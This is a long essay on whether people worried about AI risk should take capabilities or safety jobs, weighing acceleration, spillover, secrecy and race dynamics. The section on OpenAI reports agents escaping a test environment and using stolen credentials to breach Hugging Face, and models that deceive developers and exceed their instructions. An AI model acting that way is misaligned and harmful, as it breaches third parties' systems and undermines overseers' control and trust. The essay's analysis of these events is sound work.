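80,000 Hours asked 22 people, whom it considered well informed and knew to hold a range of views, about taking jobs that advance capabilities. Of the eleven who replied, three (Experts 3, 5 and 9) were broadly against it, three (Experts 8, 10 and 11) were broadly in favour, and the other five gave mixed or conditional answers.

The experts' main disagreement was not over whether acceleration is bad. Expert 10 agreed that it is, but thought that one engineer or researcher usually makes little difference, and that it isn't hard to outweigh the harm by helping an organisation do better safety research or by gaining skills and connections. Expert 8 tried to estimate how much one person adds. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person adds about a six-thousandth to that total. Expert 8 thought this tiny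 compared with the good that a concerned person could do by leading a new area of research or shaping an organisation's decisions. Expert 8 also thought that much of safety researchers' value comes from their influence on colleagues, and that their research matters less.

Expert 9 came to the opposite conclusion, arguing that talent is spread so unevenly that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress. A talented person who chooses safety over capabilities therefore both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. This is a fair objection to the figure of one in 6,000, in which a student's conference paper and a breakthrough at a leading company count equally, though it is less relevant to an average engineer. Expert 9 also allowed that safety teams at much-criticised companies are probably doing useful work, and warned that some companies with a reputation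 for safety have large teams devoted to capabilities.

Expert 5 was stricter about the effect on other people. Publishing advances, showing off exciting abilities and making AI look profitable all draw more people and money into the field, so Expert 5 recommended only companies that stay away from the frontier and keep their research secret.

Expert 11 set the strictest condition for taking part. This expert thought the risk depended chiefly on whether the first few leading companies could trust one another enough to agree on rules and enforce them. On this view, a capabilities job is worthwhile if the employee honestly persuades one company that a rival is 1% less likely to betray it. An effect of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. Expert 11 added that people who can't judge whether they are having such an effect should stay out of capabilities research. That would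 rule out most graduates, since a new employee probably couldn't detect a 1% change in how much executives trust a competitor.

Senior roles can offer more influence over safety, but some also do more to advance capabilities. Expert 1 was happy for junior people to join to gain skills, but thought that some senior jobs, such as raising money or generating excitement about a company's results, do a lot to advance capabilities and teach little that is useful for safety. Expert 4 cared more about influence, and favoured joining a company to lobby for safety only if the role was very senior. Their advice suggests that the graduate should expect to gain skills from the job but not count on much influence. Expert 10 was more hopeful about ordinary employees, and thought they should spend at least 95% of their time doing their jobs well and the rest questioning decisions and saying when they are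 unhappy, because managers take criticism from strong performers more seriously.

The even split among the experts' replies means little, because the charity chose people partly for their differences and half of them did not answer. The replies are also several years old. The experts whose arguments relied on influence could only predict how a company would treat worried staff when safety became expensive.

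### The evidence from OpenAI

Some events at OpenAI have since tested that prediction. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). So OpenAI's safety staff had not prevented a serious failure, and the company was not showing the "utmost caution" that *I Would Have Solved Alignment* had predicted from the builders of the first AGI.

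The company responded by tightening its security and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

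The scrapping of Astra 6.1 is the best evidence that people inside a company can influence releases. People at the company tested the model and reported bad results, and management cancelled the launch. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) noted that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call it a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

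It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to people who fear a catastrophe. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and ignores their instructions, so a purely commercial company might also have held this one back. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so the decision stopped a release but not the model's development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, and cancelling a launch doesn't reduce the danger of such escapes. GPT-6 Astra had also recently passed the company's standards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, in some cases inventing false identities to deceive software developers.

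Outside pressure may have given the researchers more influence. In early September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the escaped agents, citing reports that the company might have limited an independent audit of the incident. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the cancelled release as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. If managers listened to the researchers partly because politicians were watching, some of the credit belongs to whoever alerted the politicians, who may work elsewhere.

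### The dismissals

A few days after shelving the model, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of what each side said.

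OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, which it did not disclose. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that advanced models could still be monitored. According to the researchers' joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the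 three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In the letter, published on 8 October, they also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access, and they said colleagues had become afraid to speak.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names. If OpenAI's account is accurate, safety staff can keep their influence as long as they follow the rules on sharing information, but if the researchers are right, the company punished them for doing the work it had given them. Either way, the graduate should be less confident about passing on information than about running tests. The company has approved reporting a dangerous result to a manager, but an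 employee who explains the same result to an outsider may be fired, even if talking to that outsider seems to be part of the job.

### Earlier departures

The shelved model looks more impressive compared with OpenAI's record two years earlier. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's team for controlling future superhuman AI, left in May 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that Leike said the company had starved the team of resources and had not given it the computing power it had publicly promised. Someone who joined that team for its access to resources would not have received the resources they expected.

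Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model discussed earlier, also worked at OpenAI. He says that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about security and received an official warning for it. He also says that when the company later fired him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* quotes his account and concludes that the company was treating any expression of concern as a threat. This case is especially discouraging because employees should be able to take concerns to the board without going outside the company.

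Others lost influence more quietly. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, said he left OpenAI partly because of restrictions on publishing, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to another job, and a former senior employee said Mądry had for a time been the only person in a safety role with any power.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at several technology companies. Executives support a safety or ethics team at first, lose enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut its funding. Some members protest in public. The company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everybody's responsibility.

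These cases probably understate how effective insiders are, since resignations make news more often than managers quietly accepting a researcher's advice. They also come mostly from one company. But they show that influence gained in one year can disappear in the next, so the graduate should reduce any estimate that assumes five years of steady influence. Someone who expects to be effective for only one of those years should count a fifth of the benefit.

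### Lending the company a good name

Even if all the benefits so far are real, the graduate could still do harm by making the company look responsible. Remmelt Ellen called this safety-washing in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), arguing that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers for capabilities work, persuade politicians and sell its products to the public. Ellen also doubted that safety researchers control what they work on, because a company under competitive pressure can move them to commercial projects and dismiss them if they refuse.

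Ellen complained that some of the jobs 80,000 Hours listed at AI companies, such as IT support and prompt engineering, mainly helped the companies grow. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at an AI company could be the best career step for some readers, even outside safety. A reader then asked whether its recommendations gave the companies some of its own good reputation, and whether concerned employees did enough good to make up for that. The charity removed one software engineering post that Ellen had flagged and kept most of the others.

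The effect on recruitment and sales also speeds up the field, so it belongs on the same side of the comparison as the direct effect. Suppose a safety team of 100 people attracts 1% more staff and money to a company that accounts for a quarter of the field's effort. The field's effort then rises by 0.25%, and progress by 0.1% if the earlier assumption about diminishing returns holds. Over five years that brings dangerous AI about 1.8 days closer, or 26 minutes for each member of the team. An average capabilities researcher brought it about 16 minutes closer over three years. Per year, a safety researcher could therefore speed up the field about as much through the company's image as a capabilities researcher does through their work.

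The figure would be lower if some of the extra staff and money came from rival AI companies, because the field as a whole would then gain less. It would also be lower if someone else would take a job that a concerned person refused. The commenter who favoured taking jobs at AI companies told Ellen that the replacement would be less able and less worried, and that the company would still advertise its safety team. When someone else asked why it would be worse for concerned people to fill these posts, Ellen answered that it can be limiting to treat the choice only as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. A well-known charity's endorsement probably affects a company's image more than one unknown graduate's decision to join.

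The effect on politicians could matter more than the minutes. If a company's safety team helps convince legislators that they can leave safety to the industry, the legislators may not pass a law that would have slowed every developer. But the essay's argument about credibility also relies on governments listening to people who work at leading companies. Whether an employee's standing helps or hurts therefore depends on what legislators hear. Staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* told the government that companies can't slow down alone, which is the opposite of what a company would say to avoid regulation. An employee who isn't allowed to speak or publish freely can't correct the company when it cites their work as a reason not to regulate it.

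## Choosing safety research that may also advance capabilities

The acceleration objection still applies if the graduate turns down the job training new models and goes into safety research instead. Someone who finds out why a model fails may also learn how to make it work better, and other people can then use that knowledge to build more powerful systems. RLHF is the most disputed example, but a finding can help capabilities even if it never becomes a commercial technique.

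### From a finding to a more capable design

Interpretability researchers study how a network computes its answers. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah, a leading figure in the field, expected this work to change how AI is designed. Developers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored well. With better tools, they could understand why a model works and improve it deliberately. Olah thought this would improve safety, since people who understand a system can better foresee its failures. But the same understanding would help them make it more powerful.

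One example is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that gives them access to every earlier word in a text. Induction heads are parts of this mechanism that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" after another "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads may account for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

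Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), a paper on state space models. These models carry forward a compressed summary of a text instead of looking back at all of it. They therefore need less computation to process long texts, but they predicted language less well than models with attention. Fu and colleagues turned the behaviour of induction heads into a simple test, found that existing state space models did badly on it, and designed a new component that passed. A small model combining this component with two layers of attention predicted web text better than a standard attention model of the same size.

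It is harder to say how much time the finding saved. AI researchers had tested networks on similar recall tasks since at least 2014, so they might soon have noticed the weakness anyway. Such cases also seem to have been rare. In spring 2023 a commenter on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same lab. The commenter thought most progress apart from scale came from changing a model's design and seeing what helped. But others had pointed out that this gets expensive as models grow, which might lead capabilities researchers to look to interpretability for ideas.

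Each lost day adds a risk of roughly 3 to 128 in a million, according to the earlier estimates.

| What the safety work gives the field | Time saved | Risk added |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an average capabilities researcher's contribution | 1.6 minutes | 0.003 to 0.14 in a million |
| An idea worth a day of progress | 1 day | 3 to 128 in a million |
| An idea worth a month of progress | 30 days | 90 to 3,840 in a million |

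An ordinary safety project probably belongs near the top of the table, where the harm is so small that almost any real contribution to safety outweighs it. The difficult decisions are about the rare findings near the bottom.

### Trying to measure the overlap

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities tried to measure how closely safety and capabilities go together. They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score. To calculate it, they converted the models' results on twelve tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning to a common scale, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

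They next checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on safety tests. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 100% when the rankings are identical. They made a second comparison with the computing power used to train each model, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

Two common tests of alignment with human preferences did badly, because their scores tended to rise with capabilities. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with capabilities and 79.8% with computing power. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had correlations of 62.1% and 61.5%. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So a company could train a larger model, get a higher "alignment" score and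 advertise progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this *safetywashing*. Ellen used the word slightly differently, for the way a safety team improves a company's image.

These figures describe models from early 2024, with Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B among the strongest. They may not hold for models that work as agents for hours at a time.

A more important limit of the method for the graduate is that a high correlation shows only that more capable models get better safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. Similarly, taller children read better than shorter ones, mostly because they are older, but reading lessons don't make children grow. A high correlation does suggest that the score would have risen without the graduate, as companies trained larger models. It is therefore a reason to expect less benefit from work aimed at that score, but little evidence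 about how much harm the work would do.

A more direct test would be to apply a safety technique to one model and measure how much its safety and its capabilities each change. Ren and colleagues mention techniques that make models harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable, and these would do well on this test. But the test would miss the kind of spillover described above. Olsson and colleagues didn't make any model more capable when they described induction heads, and the gain came months later, when other people built something with the idea.

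Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be distinct from capabilities, since plausible arguments pointed both ways. They recommended that anyone who creates a new safety test report its correlation with capabilities. If experts struggle to predict whether a test will be distinct from capabilities, researchers should be modest about predicting which topics won't advance them.

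### Which topic to study

A safety researcher has to choose a topic, then decide whether to publish the results, whom to tell if they don't, and when to release what they have held back. A careful choice of topic can make the later decisions unnecessary. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis advised people worried about spillover to prefer areas of safety with no application to capabilities. They advised those who stay in interpretability to look for its safer parts and to learn how the field can enhance capabilities, so that they recognise a risky result.

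In its *2018 update* (2018), MIRI thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory, and that researchers couldn't easily tell which in advance. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number, so that the true answer always lies between them. It protects users from rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. If the theory of safe AI resembles it, researchers should spread their results as widely as they can. Nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

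Basic theory takes years to spill over into capabilities research. MIRI accepted that the danger was smaller if AGI was near, because a new theory would hardly have time to influence that research. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can worry less about spillover, but also has less reason to expect the theory to be ready in time.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* objects to avoiding research topics because they might advance capabilities. It argues that building a general intelligence that does what people intend requires knowing how to build a general intelligence, so promising alignment work will have implications for capabilities. A researcher who avoids everything that could help capabilities may be left with work that leads nowhere. A commenter on Soares's post went further, saying that effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, since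 people who can steer a powerful AI can get more out of it.

That claim is too strong, because a method for detecting when a model is lying, for example, needn't make the model more capable. But the essay is right that the topic with the least spillover isn't always the best one. A project that lowers the risk by 10 in a million but adds 2 in a million through spillover is better than one with no spillover that lowers it by 1 in a million.

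Some spillover is welcome. Another comment under the post expressed hope for a "negative alignment tax", where making a system safe would also make it more capable, so that safe systems would progress faster than unsafe ones. Even careless developers would have a selfish reason to adopt such a technique. But it would still leave less time to prepare, and its discoverers could end up leading the race they feared.

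### Whether to publish

Under its 2018 policy of privacy by default, MIRI released a result only when somebody made a specific decision to do so, usually because publication promised some benefit to safety. (Biologists face a similar decision about findings that could help someone make a weapon.)

MIRI had other reasons besides fear of spillover for keeping its research private. It wanted "deconfusion", meaning clear concepts for problems that nobody yet knew how to state, and thought its half-formed ideas would be of little use to anyone else. It compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. Explaining early ideas to outsiders also took time. And some researchers had begun to avoid promising ideas because they hadn't checked whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported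 thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they knew nothing would be shared outside the group.

MIRI expected that withholding its results would make it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, let donors see less of what they were funding, and reduce the useful feedback it got from scientists elsewhere. Other safety researchers would also be unable to build on its ideas as they appeared, although MIRI wasn't very worried about that. It also pointed out that the longer it waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to waste effort rediscovering it.

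Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported limited progress on the research that MIRI's leaders had been most excited about. According to MIRI, Soares said this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI later scaled back its plans for alignment research, and by 2024 it was expanding its work on communications and governance.

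The most detailed inside account is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue between Kwa and two other forum users. Kwa worked with a small MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023 and said it had been "overly cautious" about sharing information. By Kwa's account, the fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities, and that it might reach OpenAI through other safety researchers if the team talked freely to them. Kwa thought the team lacked the evidence to believe this and should have shared more.

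The rules were also hard to follow. Soares mentored the team but kept most of his own detailed models from it, because they were close to insights about capabilities. Members could share their own ideas freely but needed his approval to share his ideas. Since the point of the project was to learn how he thought, members couldn't easily tell whose ideas were whose. Sharing anything meant a long conversation about which ideas it had come from, so people were reluctant to share.

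When the team did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems with the work that Kwa would have left the project earlier if those problems had come up sooner. Secrecy can let a mistake that an outsider could spot in an afternoon take up months of several people's time, and if dangerous AI is only a few years away, those months are lost preparation time. A secretive group can lose more of that time by working on the wrong problem than it gains by withholding a minor insight.

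None of this proves that secrecy caused the research to fail. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems, and difficulty in communicating with Soares. The problems were hard, and MIRI might have made no more progress even if it had worked in public. Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy kept something dangerous from getting out. Byrnes said he couldn't judge who was right about MIRI's caution because he didn't know the secrets.

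Kwa suggested that a group work in the open until it starts to produce impressive results and then go private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once. This gives researchers criticism early, when they most need it. But competitors can read everything the group shares before it goes private, and may be able to work out the next step.

### Whom to tell

Soares took a similar position on interpretability in 2023. He supported the research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought secrecy would hinder the growth the field needed. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capabilities improvements first, and researchers would have to start working privately before then. He said anyone who wanted AI research kept private should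 start with open capabilities research, which he considered far more harmful.

He favoured a network of researchers across organisations, rather than each working alone. Members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. One reader proposed lists of trusted people, confidentiality agreements and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that these would make research less efficient. Such a network allows some outside criticism, which MIRI's arrangement mostly didn't. But it depends on every member keeping the promise, and a member who moves to a capabilities team takes the knowledge with them.

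Another reader thought Soares underestimated the downside because he pictured interpretability as a search for a few big insights. Much of interpretability is toolmaking, and tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, as happened with cars and programming libraries. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so.

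Greenblatt's scenarios imply that each day of lost preparation adds 21 to 128 in a million to the risk of catastrophe, so the six months lost in that trade would add about 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Giving every developer good tools could plausibly lower the risk by more than that, but only if the tools reveal the failures that matter. The reader's argument is strongest for tools that many people have to use and weakest for a single idea that a few experts could apply.

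### When to release an idea

Byrnes had a rule for ideas that looked important to capabilities. When he had an AI idea that would matter a great deal if true, and that people would have to discover to build AGI, he kept it to himself. If the idea was right, somebody else would eventually publish it, and he could then talk freely about the safety research that depended on it. Until then, he could keep thinking about it in private.

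Suppose the idea would speed up the whole field by 2%, and others will find it in six months. If Byrnes publishes now, dangerous AI arrives about three and a half days sooner, which adds between 77 and 467 in a million to the risk on Greenblatt's figures. If others will find it in a month, publishing brings dangerous AI only about half a day closer, but withholding the idea also delays other people's safety work by only a month. The length of the wait affects both sides about equally, so Byrnes mainly has to judge whether the idea would help capabilities more than safety during that time.

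The rule of waiting for someone else to publish an idea works when others are bound to find it, because the safety research that depends on it is then delayed but not lost. If an idea is useful for safety and nobody else is likely to have it, the wait could last forever. Christiano's overhang argument also counts against holding back an easy trick.

Byrnes publishes some things and withholds others. He called the process "super annoying and stressful" because he never learns whether he decided correctly. The table above suggests that most researchers will seldom face such hard decisions. They can publish by default and ask a few trusted colleagues about the occasional result that might save capabilities researchers days or weeks.

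### Could successful safety work make the disaster worse?

The harms discussed so far are side effects of safety research, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that the research can also do harm by succeeding. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death.

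Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

This argument implies that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

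One reply is that safety might improve faster than danger. There are three arguments against this. The first is that every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or devices, such as a regulator or an off switch. The second is that near-perfect safety requires great precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. The third is that even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will still fluctuate, and a brief lapse becomes more destructive as systems grow more powerful.

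Developers might instead learn from the first failure, or limit the damage it does. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if it is wrong to help the climber on one climb, it is wrong on every climb. They do not object to ordinary measures to limit damage, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread, unless these encourage people to build more powerful systems.

Cappelen and colleagues' own example of a terrorist shows the weakness in their argument. He plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the authorities can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, but they should obviously still save it. Minimising the size of the first disaster is the wrong goal when worse ones will follow regardless. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure what will follow with AI, and that an early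 disaster might make later ones less likely. That is possible, but the argument now depends on how people react to accidents. Unlike the climber, whose fall ends her climb, an AI company that has an accident can repair the damage and carry on.

Premise 3 also fits some kinds of safety work much better than others. Making a model reliable enough to sell is a lot like handing the climber chalk. Running a test that persuades a company to shelve a model, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is like keeping the climber lower. One forum reader of the paper objected that the chalk example is a very poor match for a halt to development, the main measure many people propose. Another reader found the argument excellent and admitted that it applied to their own alignment methods.

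### Preventing accidents or using them

Cappelen and Hawthorne returned to accidents in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), written with another philosopher, Simon Goldstein. They argue that one way for humanity to survive is to ban research into extremely powerful AI. People may not support a ban until something goes badly wrong, so safety work that prevents accidents could make a ban less likely. They recommend *accident leveraging*, using an accident, once it has happened, to win support for a ban.

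A simple comparison shows when preventing an accident would backfire. Let *q* be the chance of a later catastrophe if development continues after the accident, and *s* the chance that the accident leads to a lasting ban that averts the catastrophe. Let *q′* be the chance of the later catastrophe if safety work prevents the accident. Leaving aside the people the accident itself would kill, the safety work raises the risk of catastrophe only if

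**q′ > (1 − s) × q**

If *q* is 20% and *s* is 5%, allowing the accident leaves a risk of 19%. Safety work that only prevents the accident leaves it at 20%, which is worse. But if the work also makes later systems safer and lowers the risk to 15%, preventing the accident is clearly better. So the argument is strongest against safeguards that work only on today's systems.

*Automation and Its Discontents*, by Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, replies to *AI Survival Stories* rather than to the argument about the climber. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. A company can present a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one may come too late. There may be no useful accident at all, because a deceptive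 AI could behave well until it is powerful enough to win. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to rapid automation to build support for a ban, although they admit this plan also has ethical problems.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they had proposed putting more effort into turning an accident into policy after it happens, not causing accidents or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They were also sceptical about the alternative, because they knew of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field, and they thought AI would be harder to withdraw the more widely people used it.

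That clarification removes much of the conflict with ordinary safety research. Someone can try to prevent accidents and still make use of the ones that happen. The escape of OpenAI's agents led to tighter security and political pressure, though nobody had let it happen on purpose. Sterri and Skjelbred add a practical reason to keep trying to prevent accidents, since people who did nothing to stop one will struggle to convince anyone when they use it to argue for a ban.

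## Accounting for what others do: races, refusal and agreed slowdowns

The estimates so far treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed. But many concerned people face the same choice as the graduate, and companies change their plans when a new competitor appears. A choice that does almost no harm when one person makes it may do much more harm when many people make it or rivals react.

### Small harms from many people

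On the earlier figures, an average researcher speeds up the field by about 16 minutes and an unusually influential one by about 13 hours. If 300 average researchers and ten influential ones each decide their effect is too small to matter and do the work, together they bring dangerous AI forward by about nine days.

Even that may be too low, because each estimate assumes that somebody else would have done much of the work. If all 310 stay away, the companies may run out of replacements. With no replacements, the total would be about 27 days.

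The assumption also fails when the likely replacement is another concerned person. Suppose two friends who fear AI are the only good candidates for a job. Each reasons that accepting does no harm because the other would take the job anyway. But if both refused, the job would stay unfilled, so together they cause work that each considers inevitable.

The nine days are a reason for anyone who counts a tiny benefit to count an equally tiny harm. They aren't a reason by themselves to stay out, because benefits add up too.

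Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist and early investor in the AI company Anthropic, has a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He granted that critics of this policy had a fair point under functional decision theory, under which, roughly, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. He added that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money from others.

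Wei Dai, a cryptographer who turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic, didn't accept that use of the theory. He guessed that people differ too much in their values, beliefs and attitudes to risk for one person's decision to settle another's. He had declined for more ordinary reasons. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour. Dai's approach is easier to apply, because the graduate can ask who would hear about their decision and be swayed by it, without guessing how many strangers think the way they do.

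### When one group decides for everyone

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If ten teams discover a dangerous method and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose publishing the method would do more harm than good, and each team has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite.

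| Teams that know the method | Chance that at least one publishes | Chance if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

The table assumes the teams make mistakes independently. If they all read the same forum and share a blind spot, adding teams raises the danger less, and a vote gives less protection. Voting can also be impractical, since a team can't ask outsiders about a secret method without revealing some of it. But a team about to publish can at least ask why others who probably know the method have kept quiet.

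Founding an AI company is this kind of decision, because one group of optimists can add a competitor even if everyone else thinks it's a bad idea. Taking an ordinary job at one is different, since the company will train its next model whether or not the graduate joins. But job seekers are still subject to a milder bias. If 100 concerned people consider working at AI companies and only the ten most hopeful take jobs there, those ten have probably overestimated what they will achieve. A graduate who is much more hopeful than equally well-informed friends should therefore lower their estimate of what they can achieve.

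### Whether to join a race

People worried about AI who found or join AI companies often argue that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so careful people should try to build it first. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, tests this argument with simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

In her basic arms race, two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that any building may destroy everything, which costs both players ten units. If *p* is the chance of destruction, a player who builds instead of holding back gains

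**9 − 20*p*** if the rival holds back, and **9 − 10*p*** if the rival builds.

| Chance of destruction | Gain from building if the rival holds back | Gain from building if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | −1 | 4 |
| 95% | −10 | −0.5 |

A player should always build below 45% and never build above 90%. Between those figures, each player should do whatever the other does, so both can be content to hold back if each trusts the other to hold back.

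Grace stresses that the numbers are invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If that loss is 1,000 units, a player whose rival holds back should build only if the chance of destruction is below about 0.9%. If the rival is building, though, the limit is still 90%, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. But if the second builder raises the chance of destruction by one percentage point, perhaps by making the first one hurry, it loses ten units on average, more than it could gain by building. If it instead lowers the chance by a point because it is more careful, it gains ten.

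Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities and is more likely than the careful player to misuse a victory. The careful player does best by putting everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. The result depends on how much safety work carries over, and Grace doesn't think the model is very good. But it shows that a careful developer who can't win may do more good than one who races.

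### Anthropic's case for building leading models

Anthropic is the best-known test of these ideas. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with the company's leaders, and Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic has presented itself ever since as more responsible than the other leading companies.

Anthropic says it needs powerful models to study how to make them safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts strict safety rules, rivals feel pressure to match them, and governments eventually make them binding. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough protections. Earlier that year it said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up the field. It had trained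 the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research before selling it.

A critic argued in 2023 that Anthropic had sped up the field. He guessed that, over about nine months, its existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months. His main reason was that OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. He thought hardly anyone else was close to OpenAI, so without Anthropic it could have relaxed for longer. Each company's new features then pushed the other to find more.

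Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was small. With many companies in the field, he thought, OpenAI would have felt pressure anyway. He also doubted that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, he argued, it would have kept doing research, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. He thought politicians would also have started paying attention later.

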